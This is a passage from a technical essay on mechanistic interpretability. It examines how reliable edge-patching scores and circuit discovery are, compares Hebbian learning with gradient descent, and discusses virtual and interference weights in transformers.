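An edge patch mixes values from two runs, and sometimes no real input could produce the mixture. Suppose B and C both copy A, and R = ReLU(B − C). B and C are always equal, so R is always 0. But if A is 2 and a patch replaces C's output to R with 0, R becomes 2. The patch shows a large effect for the edge from C to R, even though R is 0 in every normal run.

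Whether this effect misleads depends on the claim. C keeps R at 0, so the score correctly measures what would happen without C's signal. But a researcher would be wrong to conclude from the score that R helps produce the model's usual answers.

The best-known dispute about such effects concerns subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Consider three neurons that receive an input x, which is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run:

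h₁ = x, h₂ = x, h₃ = 0

y = h₁ + 2h₃

The output does not depend on h₂, and h₃ never varies, so only h₁ normally changes the output. Patching along the direction (0, 1, 1) sets the sum of h₂ and h₃ to its counterfactual value. That sum is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run, so the patch subtracts 1 from each of the two activations. The activations go from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 0, −1), which gives y = 1 − 2 = −1, the counterfactual output. The patch appears to succeed completely, but it left h₁ unchanged and produced this output by using the variation in h₂ to activate h₃.

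Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a case of this in GPT-2 Small and called it an interpretability illusion. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name and the heads that copy the other name. Patching one direction in this block lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole block raised it by 8% (figures cited in *Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). The illusion was slightly stronger with 100 directions than with one, so it is not limited to single directions.

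In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu and colleagues dispute how common the problem is in practice. They also argue that a direction is useful if it lets researchers predict and change the model's behaviour, even if the effect runs through a dormant route. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues think the disagreement goes away once each side states what its explanation is for. That seems right for someone who only wants to steer the model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model computes its answer unaided, which is the usual reason for drawing a circuit.

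This form of the illusion does not affect ordinary edge patching. Patching a whole edge replaces the sender's entire signal on that edge with one it produced on a real input, so a direction that is constant in the sender's output stays constant. Patching only one learned direction of the signal doesn't guarantee this. In either case, the receiver's total input can still be unnatural, as with R above.

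Researchers disagree less about whether interventions produce unusual activations. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested three popular methods, all of which change directions or features instead of whole edges. The difference between altered and natural activations was larger than the difference between two sets of natural activations, even when the model's behaviour looked right. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect later components, so a large difference alone does not show that a result is spurious.

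One way to check an edge score is to compare the patched activation with natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records each component's mean and covariance on ordinary inputs, then flags patched activations that lie too far from them. It classes a flagged activation as harmful if the patch moves the output by at least 10% of the original difference between the two responses. That rule can pick out cases to examine, but a genuine mechanism would also produce a large effect. The distance cut-off also needs care, because natural vectors of 64 numbers typically lie about 8 units from their mean when distance is scaled by the covariance. In edge patching, the check should be applied to the receiver's input, because a sender's signal taken from a real counterfactual run is always natural on its own.

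### Scores that depend on the set-up

Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in how finely they divided the model, whether they patched nodes, edges or paths, what they replaced the signal with, and which tokens they patched. They also differed in which run they patched and whether they patched inside or outside the circuit.

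These choices greatly changed the score of the name-task circuit. The published test gave 87%, but other reasonable versions gave more than 100% or less than 0%. The score depended on the choice of nodes or edges, the choice of token positions, and the replacement value. Using activations from other sentences as replacements gave lower scores than using mean activations, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Averaging over more sentences gave a higher score.

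When John gave the drink, the circuit also did consistently better on sentences that began "John and Mary" than on those that began "Mary and John". The middle half of the scores for individual sentences could span 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it is far too strong on some sentences and too weak on others.

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts does not by itself determine the best circuit. They suggest replacing signals with zeros if the explanation should include how the model decides that a name comes next, and with means if it should cover only the choice between the names. Their results concern whole circuits, but the same choices affect every edge score, which search methods use to decide which edges to keep.

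Applying a cut-off to edge scores can turn small differences between scores into large differences between circuits. With a cut-off of 0.1, an edge that scores 0.101 is kept and one that scores 0.099 is dropped, even if another sample of sentences would reverse their order. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces much of the instability in published methods to this step and to averaging over limited data. Scores also varied between inputs when measured exactly rather than estimated from gradients, although the computation required limited that test to two tasks in GPT-2 Small. The analysis counts every edge equally, so it does not show whether the strongest edges consistently appear in the circuit while the weaker ones vary.

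### Many circuits can fit the same behaviour

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known, and these behaved as they should. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models, one each for the name task, the Greater-Than task, completing Python documentation, and induction (continuing a repeated pattern).

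| Test | What a circuit has to do | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Beat the full model about as often as the model beats it | None |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with no task information when patched out | Induction |
| Minimality | Contain no edge that matters as little as a randomly added one | Induction, documentation |

Minimality is the most relevant test for edge scores because it gives them a baseline. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded how much the result changed. They repeated this 10,000 times for the name and Greater-Than tasks. An edge in the published circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the result no more than removing one of these random edges typically does. About 20% of the edges in the name-task circuit, and about 50% in the Greater-Than circuit,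 could be removed without making the circuit noticeably less faithful.

The published circuits were still much better than chance. Those for the name and Greater-Than tasks were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a random circuit of that size will usually miss an important edge. If a task required 100 edges, a circuit that included each edge with probability 0.9 would contain all of them only about 3 times in 100,000.

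On the same two tasks, Shi and colleagues also found that patching every edge in the model with counterfactual signals did less damage than patching only the circuit. This did not happen when they patched with zeros. The difference may arise because patching every edge reproduces the counterfactual run, while patching only some edges mixes it with the original run. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by. They did not measure how often their own equivalence and independence tests miss a faulty circuit.

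A circuit that passes such tests may not be the only one that does. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then labeled the circuits' neurons with simple logical operations and found an average of 536 consistent labelings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

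As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. The last few layers of a more realistic network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, had only ten neurons in all but contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

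Some of these circuits presumably differ only by an edge or two that does nothing, so the totals overstate the number of distinct mechanisms. But selecting for the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. The networks were also tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models might behave differently, though they think anyone who expects this should explain why.

Each edge of the XOR network still has only one effect once the inputs, replacement value and metric are fixed. But the scores cannot identify one circuit as the real one, at least not if the only test is whether a circuit matches the model's output.

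### One set of prompts

An edge can score 0 because it has no effect on the prompts tested, even if it matters on others. Suppose R = ReLU(A − 3), and the prompts only give A values of 0 and 2. R is 0 for every prompt, and patching the edge from A to R doesn't change it. If another prompt sets A to 5, R is 2, and patching the edge with 0 lowers R by 2.

Zhang and colleagues review evidence that this is a practical problem. Circuits found with a fixed sentence template do not always work on paraphrases, and different counterfactual designs for the same task can lead to systematically different circuits. So an edge that matters in "John gave a drink to" might not matter in "John handed a drink to". A score from one template supports a claim about that template, but showing that an edge matters for recognising who receives something requires testing it on more varied sentences.

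### Checks for a careful study

Many of these errors leave traces that a few extra experiments can detect:

1. Divide the prompts before searching. Gong and colleagues used separate prompts to find components, calibrate the method and evaluate the result. Keeping whole sentence templates out of the search is a harder test than keeping out a few names, because a circuit can depend on the template.
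2. Patch the leading edges in both directions. A large gap between the two results points to an OR or AND gate.
3. Patch sets of edges. If the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the edges interact. After patching out a proposed circuit, score the remaining edges again to look for backups.
4. Compare the result with random edges. A fair control has the same number of edges in similar layers, and ideally does similar damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 closest to the copying heads in depth and damage. Removing those sets did not reveal the known backups, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.
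5. Repeat the main result with another reasonable replacement value, and report the spread across sentences as well as the mean.

Most of this takes relatively little compute because it covers only the edges that survive a search. Scoring all the remaining edges again takes much more, but a gradient method can narrow them down first. The gradients should come from the model with the proposed circuit already patched out, because the intact model's gradients may not reveal a dormant backup.

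## Why expect learning to strengthen particular connections?

Edge patching identifies connections that a trained network uses, but it doesn't show how training made them matter. One possible explanation comes from neuroscience, where the connection between two neurons grows stronger when one helps to activate the other. If artificial networks learn in a similar way, it makes sense to look for what they have learned in their connections.

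### Hebb's proposal

The psychologist Donald Hebb put the idea forward in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). Suppose neuron A is close enough to excite neuron B, and "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing it". Hebb proposed that one or both cells then change in a way that makes A more effective at firing B. (*The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb*, a history of the idea, quotes the full passage from page 62 of his book.)

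People usually summarise Hebb's proposal as "cells that fire together, wire together". Wang and Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, credit Hebb with the slogan, but Markram, Gerstner and Sjöström (2012), in *Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity*, trace it to a 1992 article by the neuroscientist Carla Shatz. The slogan leaves out Hebb's requirement that neuron A take part in firing neuron B, since two neurons can fire together because a third drives both. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* quotes Hebb calling the looser version, which requires only that the neurons fire together, "an old one", and finds a similar theory in a 1903 speech by Pavlov.

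Suppose A and D both have an activity of 1 whenever a light is on. The weight from A to B is 1 and the weight from D to B is 0, so only A activates B. By Hebb's wording, only the connection from A should grow, but by the slogan, both should. Edge patching would distinguish the two connections, because B changes only when A's signal to it is replaced.

Experiments since then support part of the proposal. According to *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits*, researchers first showed in 1973 that use can strengthen a connection between neurons, but for more than 20 years they did not separate the effect of the sender's signal from the effect of the receiver's firing. Later experiments controlled the timing and found that, in many preparations, a connection strengthens if the sender repeatedly fires a few milliseconds before the receiver and weakens if the order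 is reversed. Markram and colleagues think timing matters because it may indicate which neuron caused the other to fire. Anisimova, van Bommel and colleagues (2022) dispute this explanation in *Spike-timing-dependent plasticity rewards synchrony rather than causality*.

### The Hebbian rule and its runaway growth

The simplest mathematical version is

Δw = η × sender × receiver

where Δw is the change in the weight, "sender" and "receiver" stand for the two neurons' activities, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. The change depends only on the states of the two neurons. *Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* treats this as the essence of a Hebbian rule, although some versions also use the current value of the weight.

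This formula is closer to the slogan than to Hebb's proposal. In the example with the light, B's activity is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weights from A and D both rise by 0.1. D did not help activate B before the update, but it does afterwards.

The rule is also unstable, because a larger weight makes the receiver more active, which makes the next increase larger. If a receiver has a single sender whose activity is always 1, the receiver's activity equals the weight w. Each update then adds 0.1w, and after 50 updates the weight is 117 times its original size.

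The simplest remedy is to set a maximum weight. Another is decay, which subtracts a small fraction of the weight at every step:

Δw = η × (sender × receiver − γw)

Here γ sets the strength of the decay. If other inputs determine the receiver's activity, the weight settles at the average of sender × receiver, divided by γ, so it reflects how active the two neurons are together. But decay does not always limit the weight. In the runaway example, the receiver's activity equals w, so the change in w is η(1 − γ)w, and the weight still grows without limit if γ is below 1.

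Normalisation solves this by rescaling all of a receiver's incoming weights after each update so that their squares add up to 1. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the first sender's activity is 1 and the second sender is silent. The receiver's activity is then 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Hebbian rule raises the first weight to 0.66 and leaves the second at 0.8. Rescaling changes them to 0.636 and 0.771, so the second connection becomes weaker only because the first grew.

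Erkki Oja found a rule in 1982 that does nearly the same thing in one step:

Δw = η × receiver × (sender − receiver × w)

In the example it gives 0.638 and 0.771. Wang and Raj show how the rule follows from normalisation when the learning rate is small. Oja also proved that such a neuron's weights converge on the first principal component of its inputs, the weighted combination that varies most across the data. This can be a useful summary of the inputs, but the rule finds it whether or not it helps with any task.

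### Adding a reward

Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, illustrate the problem with an animal in a T-shaped maze. One group of neurons represents the animal's position at the junction, and another represents the decision to turn left. Both groups are active when the animal turns left, so a plain Hebbian rule strengthens the connections between them whether or not the animal finds food. Learning to find the food requires a third signal that indicates success. In their account, this signal reaches many connections but changes only those whose sending and receiving neurons were both active at the junction. The chemical dopamine likely carries this signal in the brain.

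The obvious formula multiplies the Hebbian update by the reward:

Δw = η × sender × receiver × reward

*Brain-inspired learning in artificial neural networks* (Schmidgall, Achterberg and colleagues, 2023) explains why this version is unreliable. Even if a weight already has its best possible value, any rewarded activity changes it and so makes it worse. Subtracting the expected reward helps, but is usually not enough in practice.

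A more effective rule adds small random changes to the receiver's activity and uses those changes in place of the activity itself:

Δw = η × sender × random change in receiver × reward

Suppose the sender's activity is 1 and the random change is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. If the reward is 3 after an increase and 2 after a decrease, the two updates are +1.5η and −1η. The weight rises by 0.25η on average, which makes the receiver more active in future. If the reward is 3 in both cases, the updates cancel and the weight does not change on average.

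As Schmidgall and colleagues note, this rule estimates the gradient of the reward with respect to the weight. A connection grows if extra activity in the receiver led to more reward, so the amount of joint activity alone doesn't determine the change. In *Hebbian Synaptic Modifications in Spiking Neurons that Learn*, Bartlett and Baxter (1999) started instead from a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises average reward. They applied it to a network of simulated neurons and derived a rule that they describe as qualitatively similar to Hebb's. Hebbian learning and gradient-based learning can therefore overlap, at least when the Hebbian version includes a suitable reward signal.

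### From Hebb to edges

No author appears to have used Hebb's idea to argue for edge patching. The researchers who developed the method gave other reasons, such as separating a node's direct influence from its indirect influence. The argument here combines premises that different authors have proposed separately:

1. Learning changes the connections between neurons.
2. Connections that help to produce a rewarded behaviour grow stronger.
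3. Therefore, what a network has learned should show in its edges, even where single neurons look unchanged.

For artificial networks, the first premise is true almost by definition. Training changes the weights and some constants that neurons add to their inputs, but not the function inside each neuron.

The second premise most closely matches *Shard Theory*, an online essay about how rewards shape what an AI system or a person comes to value. In its main example, a baby happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers a built-in reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations were active just before, making them more likely to run the next time he sees a lollipop. Udell and Noosphere89 likewise write, in a short description of the theory on the Alignment Forum, that reward reinforces the circuits that led to it. *Shard Theory* extends the idea to networks trained on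 fixed examples by treating their training as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the model's outputs don't affect what it sees next.

But the essay also gives a reason to expect growth in connections that contributed nothing. The brain's reward circuit might strengthen everything that was active over the last 30 seconds, including random twitches. According to the essay, most of this "splash damage" should disappear over time, because twitches don't reliably lead to reward. A snapshot taken early in learning could still contain many strengthened connections that have nothing to do with the behaviour. The essay also includes a warning that the whole theory will probably not work out.

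*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) describes a possibility that would be worse for the argument. All the circuits in a network may be so tightly coupled that each reward slightly changes every part of it. What the network learned would still be in its connections, but spread over so many that no small set of edges stood out. The essay leaves this question to experiments.

The conclusion needs a qualification even if both premises are true. Suppose a neuron R copies A before training and B afterwards, and that A and B are each active on a different half of the inputs. R is active on half the inputs both times, so its average activity is the same. Patching its incoming edges would show that it now responds to B, but so would comparing its activations one input at a time. Edge patching can therefore reveal changes that a summary of each neuron misses. But any change in the network's behaviour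 must also change some neuron's activation on at least one input, because otherwise the network's output would be the same.

### Gradient descent follows the error

Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which updates a weight as follows:

Δw = −η × sender × error gradient

The error gradient is the slope of the network's error with respect to the receiver's total input. It takes the place of the receiver's activity in the Hebbian rule. When the error gradient is negative, more input to the receiver would reduce the error, so the update raises the weight if the sender's activity is positive. Computing the gradient requires the right answer and the weights between the receiver and the output. A plain Hebbian rule uses neither.

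A small version of the name task shows how much this matters. Suppose a sender has an activity of 2 and connects to the logits for "Mary" and "John" with a weight of 0.5 each. Both logits are then 1. If these are the only possible answers, each has a probability of 0.5. With the standard training loss, the error gradient at each logit is the answer's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are:

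| Connection | Sender | Receiver | Error gradient | Hebbian change | Gradient descent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To "Mary" (right) | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| To "John" (wrong) | 2 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The two connections have the same joint activity, but gradient descent strengthens one and weakens the other, so joint activity doesn't determine even the direction of the change. The Hebbian updates raise both logits by 0.4, so the probabilities stay at 0.5. Gradient descent raises the probability of "Mary" to about 0.6.

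The rules also differ once the network has learned the answer. After enough updates of this kind, "Mary" has a probability of 0.95 and a logit of about 2.5. The error gradient is now −0.05, so gradient descent adds only 0.01 to the weight. The Hebbian rule would add 0.49, more than twice as much as at the start, because the receiver has become more active.

Both rules leave the weight unchanged when the sender is silent, so an input can train a connection only if it activates the connection's sender.

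Gradient descent also supports a better version of the second premise. Cutting a connection removes a signal of w × sender from the receiver. With the error as the metric and zero as the replacement, the connection's attribution score is

attribution score = −w × sender × error gradient

This score equals the gradient descent update multiplied by w and divided by η. In the example, the connection to "Mary" scores +0.5, meaning that cutting it should raise the error by about 0.5, and gradient descent strengthens it. The connection to "John" scores −0.5, and gradient descent weakens it. Negative weights with a positive score also get stronger, meaning they move further from zero. So on each example, gradient descent strengthens the connections whose slope indicates that cutting them would raise the error, regardless of the joint activity of the units they connect.

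This is a more direct reason than Hebb's rule to expect learning to strengthen useful connections. But it covers only one step on one example, and the next example may push the same weight the other way. A weight can also stop growing while its connection is still important. When "Mary" has a probability of 0.95, cutting its connection would raise the error by about 0.43, but the update adds only 0.01 to the weight.

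### A model where the two rules nearly agree

In one kind of network, gradient-based learning contains a Hebbian term exactly. A Boltzmann machine is a network of units that are either on (1) or off (0), and it assigns a probability to every pattern of activity. Training adjusts the weights to make the patterns in the data more likely. Osogami (2017), in *Boltzmann machines and energy-based models*, derives the update for a machine whose units all correspond to parts of the data:

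Δw = η × (sender × receiver − probability that the model turns both on)

The first term is Hebb's rule. The second makes the update depend on how often the model already turns both units on together. If it does so 90% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1, a training example with both units on raises the weight by only 0.01, while any other example lowers it by 0.09. The weight stops changing on average once the two units are on together as often in the model as in the data. Without the second term, the weight between any two units that ever fire together would keep growing forever.

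Osogami considers this a theoretical foundation for Hebb's rule, since the correction follows from the training objective instead of being added by hand. But it doesn't support the claim that connections grow in proportion to use. The weight between two units that often fire together may not be growing, because the model already predicts their joint activity.

### When gradient descent looks Hebbian

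Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2025), in *Emergence of Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Non-Local Learners*, found a resemblance between the two rules in ordinary networks. It depends on weight decay, which is common in standard training because it tends to help a network perform well on new data. The derivation is easiest to follow for a receiver with one sender, where receiver = w × sender:

1. Each update adds a learning signal g and subtracts the decay, so Δw = η × (g − γw).
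2. Near the end of training, the weight no longer changes on average. The average learning signal must therefore equal γw.
3. The Hebbian signal is sender × receiver, or w × sender².
4. Multiplying the two average signals gives γw × w × average of sender², which equals γ × average of receiver². This can't be negative.

The two signals therefore point the same way. If w is 0.5, γ is 0.1 and the sender's activity is 2, decay pulls the weight down by 0.05 (times the learning rate), and the learning signal has to push it up by the same amount. The Hebbian signal is 2 × 1 = 2, which also pushes the weight up. If w is −0.5, both signals are negative, so in both cases they push the weight away from zero.

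For a whole layer, the same calculation shows that the average learning signal and the average Hebbian signal overlap when all the weights are taken together, though individual weights may not follow the pattern. Koplow and colleagues also derive a version for updates from individual examples, assuming that the senders' activity vectors have about the same length. The proofs show that the overlap is positive, but it could still be small.

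To find out how large it is, they measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In one set of experiments, small networks with two layers of 128 neurons learned to classify photographs into ten categories. In another, a network of the same size and a two-layer transformer each learned to reproduce the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network with random weights, using 20,000 training examples.

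They compared four learning rules on the teacher task. Plain gradient descent and Adam, a popular variant that adjusts the step size for each weight, both use the error gradient. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error to each layer through fixed random connections. The last rule gets its updates from a separate random network that receives no information about the error. The table gives the average alignment over ten runs, at the end of training:

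| Network | Learning rule | No decay | γ = 0.00005 | γ = 0.0005 | γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Gradient descent | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| | Adam | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.66 | collapsed |
| | Direct feedback | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Transformer | Gradient descent | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| | Adam | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99 | collapsed |
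| | Direct feedback | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

"Collapsed" means that decay shrank the weights to zero. Gradient descent and Adam aligned strongly with the Hebbian rule when weight decay was strong, but had almost no alignment, or slightly negative alignment, without it. Alignment also rose with decay in the photograph task, across several activation functions.

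The pattern was less reliable in larger networks, where some layers moved against the Hebbian direction even with strong decay. The derivation requires a network to have fully settled, and Koplow and colleagues suspect that these had not, but they don't have a theory of when this happens. They did not test large models, so the figures for a two-layer transformer are weak evidence about a language model.

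Random noise has the opposite effect. When they added noise to the weights at every step, the learning signal counteracted it, and with enough noise the signal pointed against the Hebbian direction. In the teacher task, the networks that performed best on new examples generally had little alignment with the Hebbian direction, positive or negative, so updates that look Hebbian don't show that a network is learning well. The networks they trained with Hebbian rules, including Oja's, did poorly on the photographs, and by the end of training their updates were, on average, not aligned with gradient descent.

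### Why the resemblance does not show strengthening

The random rule is the clearest reason not to treat alignment as evidence for the argument about edges. Its alignment reached 0.50 in the two-layer network, although it can't learn the task. The rule keeps the overall size of the weights near a target by either adding or subtracting a random update. Without decay, it pushes the size up about as often as down. With decay, it has to keep pushing up, and that is enough to make it look Hebbian. Alignment of this kind therefore doesn't show that a network is strengthening the connections behind a useful behaviour. (Koplow and colleagues draw a similar lesson for neuroscience: Hebbian-looking changes in the brain could be a by-product of some other learning process.)

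The alignment also concerns only the learning signal, not the weight decay that makes up the rest of the update. In the earlier example, the learning signal adds 0.05 and decay subtracts 0.05, so the weight stays at 0.5. Once a network has converged, the full update averages zero for every weight. The learning signal looks most Hebbian when it is only replacing what decay removes and no connection is growing on average.

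Koplow and colleagues found that Hebbian alignment rose temporarily near the start of training in networks with ReLU neurons. This rise did not seem to depend on weight decay, and the full update, including decay, also became more Hebbian during this phase. But some neurons had Hebbian updates for many steps while others had anti-Hebbian ones, and the overall size of the weights stayed about the same or fell. The experiments measured the direction of the updates, not how each connection affected the output, so they don't show whether the connections that grew were the ones the networks came to rely on.

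## What does it mean for an edge to be strengthened?

An edge can be strengthened in three senses: its weight can grow, the signal it carries can grow, or that signal can have a larger effect on the output. Hebb's rule describes changes in weights, while edge patching measures effects on the output, so a larger edge effect after training doesn't show that the edge's weight grew.

### Weight, signal and effect

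In a network of neurons, the size of an edge effect is roughly a product of three numbers:

size of edge effect ≈ weight × change in sender's activity × downstream sensitivity

The change in activity is the difference between the clean and counterfactual runs. Multiplying it by the weight gives the change in the signal that reaches the receiver. Downstream sensitivity is how much the metric changes per unit of input to the receiver.

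Suppose an edge has an effect of 2 before training. Training could raise it to 3 in any of these ways:

| | Weight | Change in sender's activity | Downstream sensitivity | Change in signal | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Weight grew | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sender became more responsive | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Output became more sensitive | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |

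Edge patching gives the same result in all three cases, although the connection itself changed only in the case where the weight grew. In the other two, the change happened earlier or later in the network.

A weight can also grow without any change in the connection's effect. If we double all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias, and halve all its outgoing weights, the network's output stays the same on every input. Someone who compared only the incoming weights would conclude that those connections had become twice as strong.

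### From weight to effect

Weights and effects do have a simple relationship under certain conditions. To a first approximation, removing an edge with weight w changes the loss L by

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

This is the attribution score from the previous section, since the sender's activity times the error gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight. Koplow and colleagues start from the balance between weight decay and the learning signal in a network that has settled. With decay of strength γ, the average slope is then −γw, which gives

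average change in loss ≈ −w × (−γw) = γw²

This last step is an inference from their condition, not one of their results. If it holds, removing any edge should raise the average loss, and an edge with twice the weight should matter four times as much.

The estimate can be very poor when the condition holds. For example, if a model has one weight and a loss of ½(w − 1)², training with γ = 0.01 settles at w ≈ 0.99. The formula then predicts that removing the weight will raise the loss by about 0.01, but the loss actually rises by 0.5, about 51 times as much. Near a minimum, the slope is close to zero, so most of the increase in loss comes from the curvature, which the formula leaves out. If every weight had the same curvature, the true increase would still grow with w², but curvature can vary widely between weights.

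The condition also depends on ordinary weight decay and a network that has converged, and noise added to the weights can reverse the sign of the average slope. With AdamW, a popular version of Adam that applies decay separately, the decay balances a rescaled update, so the slope no longer equals −γw. The formula concerns the average loss over all the training data, so a weight may be large because it helps with legal documents, for example, and still have no effect on the network's answer about who received the drink.

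### Transformer edges have no weight of their own

An edge between two components of a transformer passes through the residual stream, so its strength depends on how the sender writes to the stream and how the receiver reads from it. Elhage and colleagues call the product of the sender's output weights and the receiver's input weights a virtual weight.

For example, suppose the stream has two numbers per position. A sending neuron writes its activation times (1, 2), and a receiving neuron reads the stream with weights (3, −1). The virtual weight is

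1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1

If training lowers the sender's second output weight from 2 to 1.5, the virtual weight rises to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The edge became stronger because one of the model's actual weights became smaller. The change also affects the sender's other edges. For a receiver that reads with weights (0, 1), the virtual weight falls from 2 to 1.5.

This complicates the comparison with Hebb's rule, which adjusts one connection according to the activity at its two ends. Gradient descent adjusts output and input weights that many edges share. The individual weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, does not change the model's behaviour. The rotation changes the individual weights but not their products, the virtual weights, so it makes more sense to compare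 virtual weights before and after training. The virtual weight between two neurons is a single number, but between two attention heads it is a matrix, so the researcher also has to decide how to measure its size.

### Large virtual weights that do nothing useful

Virtual weights can be large by accident. Models often represent more features than the stream has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so the features' directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, study what this does to connections. Suppose a model has to pass on three features through a stream of two dimensions. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

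(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87)

If the model reads each feature along the direction in which it was written, the virtual weight from each feature to itself is 1, as the task requires, but the weight to each of the others is −0.5 instead of 0. Olah and colleagues call such unwanted connections interference weights. In a more complicated toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, they found that the useful and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not separate the two kinds. They describe these results as very preliminary.

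Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then found interference in a trained transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP block with 4,096 learned features and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, which produced about 331 million virtual weights. For each weight they distinguished two properties:

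- **Effectiveness** is how much the weight changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the average loss rises when they remove the weight. It is negative if the weight does harm.

The largest direct virtual weight from the token "IN" to a logit raises the score of "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. It has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", such as the one to "T".

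Large virtual weights can also cancel. One feature responds to newlines in computer code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from token positions. These position signals arrive both directly and through attention, and their sum is roughly constant. The connection from the newline token itself is among the most helpful, but its weight is only weakly positive.

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Removing the same number by size did much more damage. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, so sorting by effectiveness finds useful connections, but it leaves too many for a person to read through. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, which would be well over 100 million in this tiny model.

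Growth in a virtual weight during training is therefore weak evidence of learning. The weight from "IN" to "utions" must have become large at some point, but probably as a side effect of fitting other connections into the same 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues also note that, because each virtual weight is a product of shared matrices, removing just one does not correspond to any edit of the original weights.

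### Models in which an edge is one weight

Another approach is to train models whose connections are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix, and they kept fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

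Their nodes are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the individual numbers in the residual stream that components read or write. An edge is one nonzero weight between two such nodes. A route from one neuron to a later one still takes at least two weights, one writing to the stream and one reading from it, but few components share each number in the stream, so the route is much easier to separate from others.

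One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type. Across 20 tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

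In such a model, a researcher could track an edge's weight through training and patch the same edge to measure its effect. But the training procedure deletes small weights, which partly guarantees that the edges the model relies on will have large weights. We couldn't assume this of an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues also say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and that they have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Turner and colleagues mention a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits in such models can be unfaithful to what the model computes.

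### Moving weights from one model to another

In ordinary models, researchers can test whether a change in weights caused a change in behaviour by copying the changed weights into the original model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a base language model with a version trained to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model and keep the input the same.

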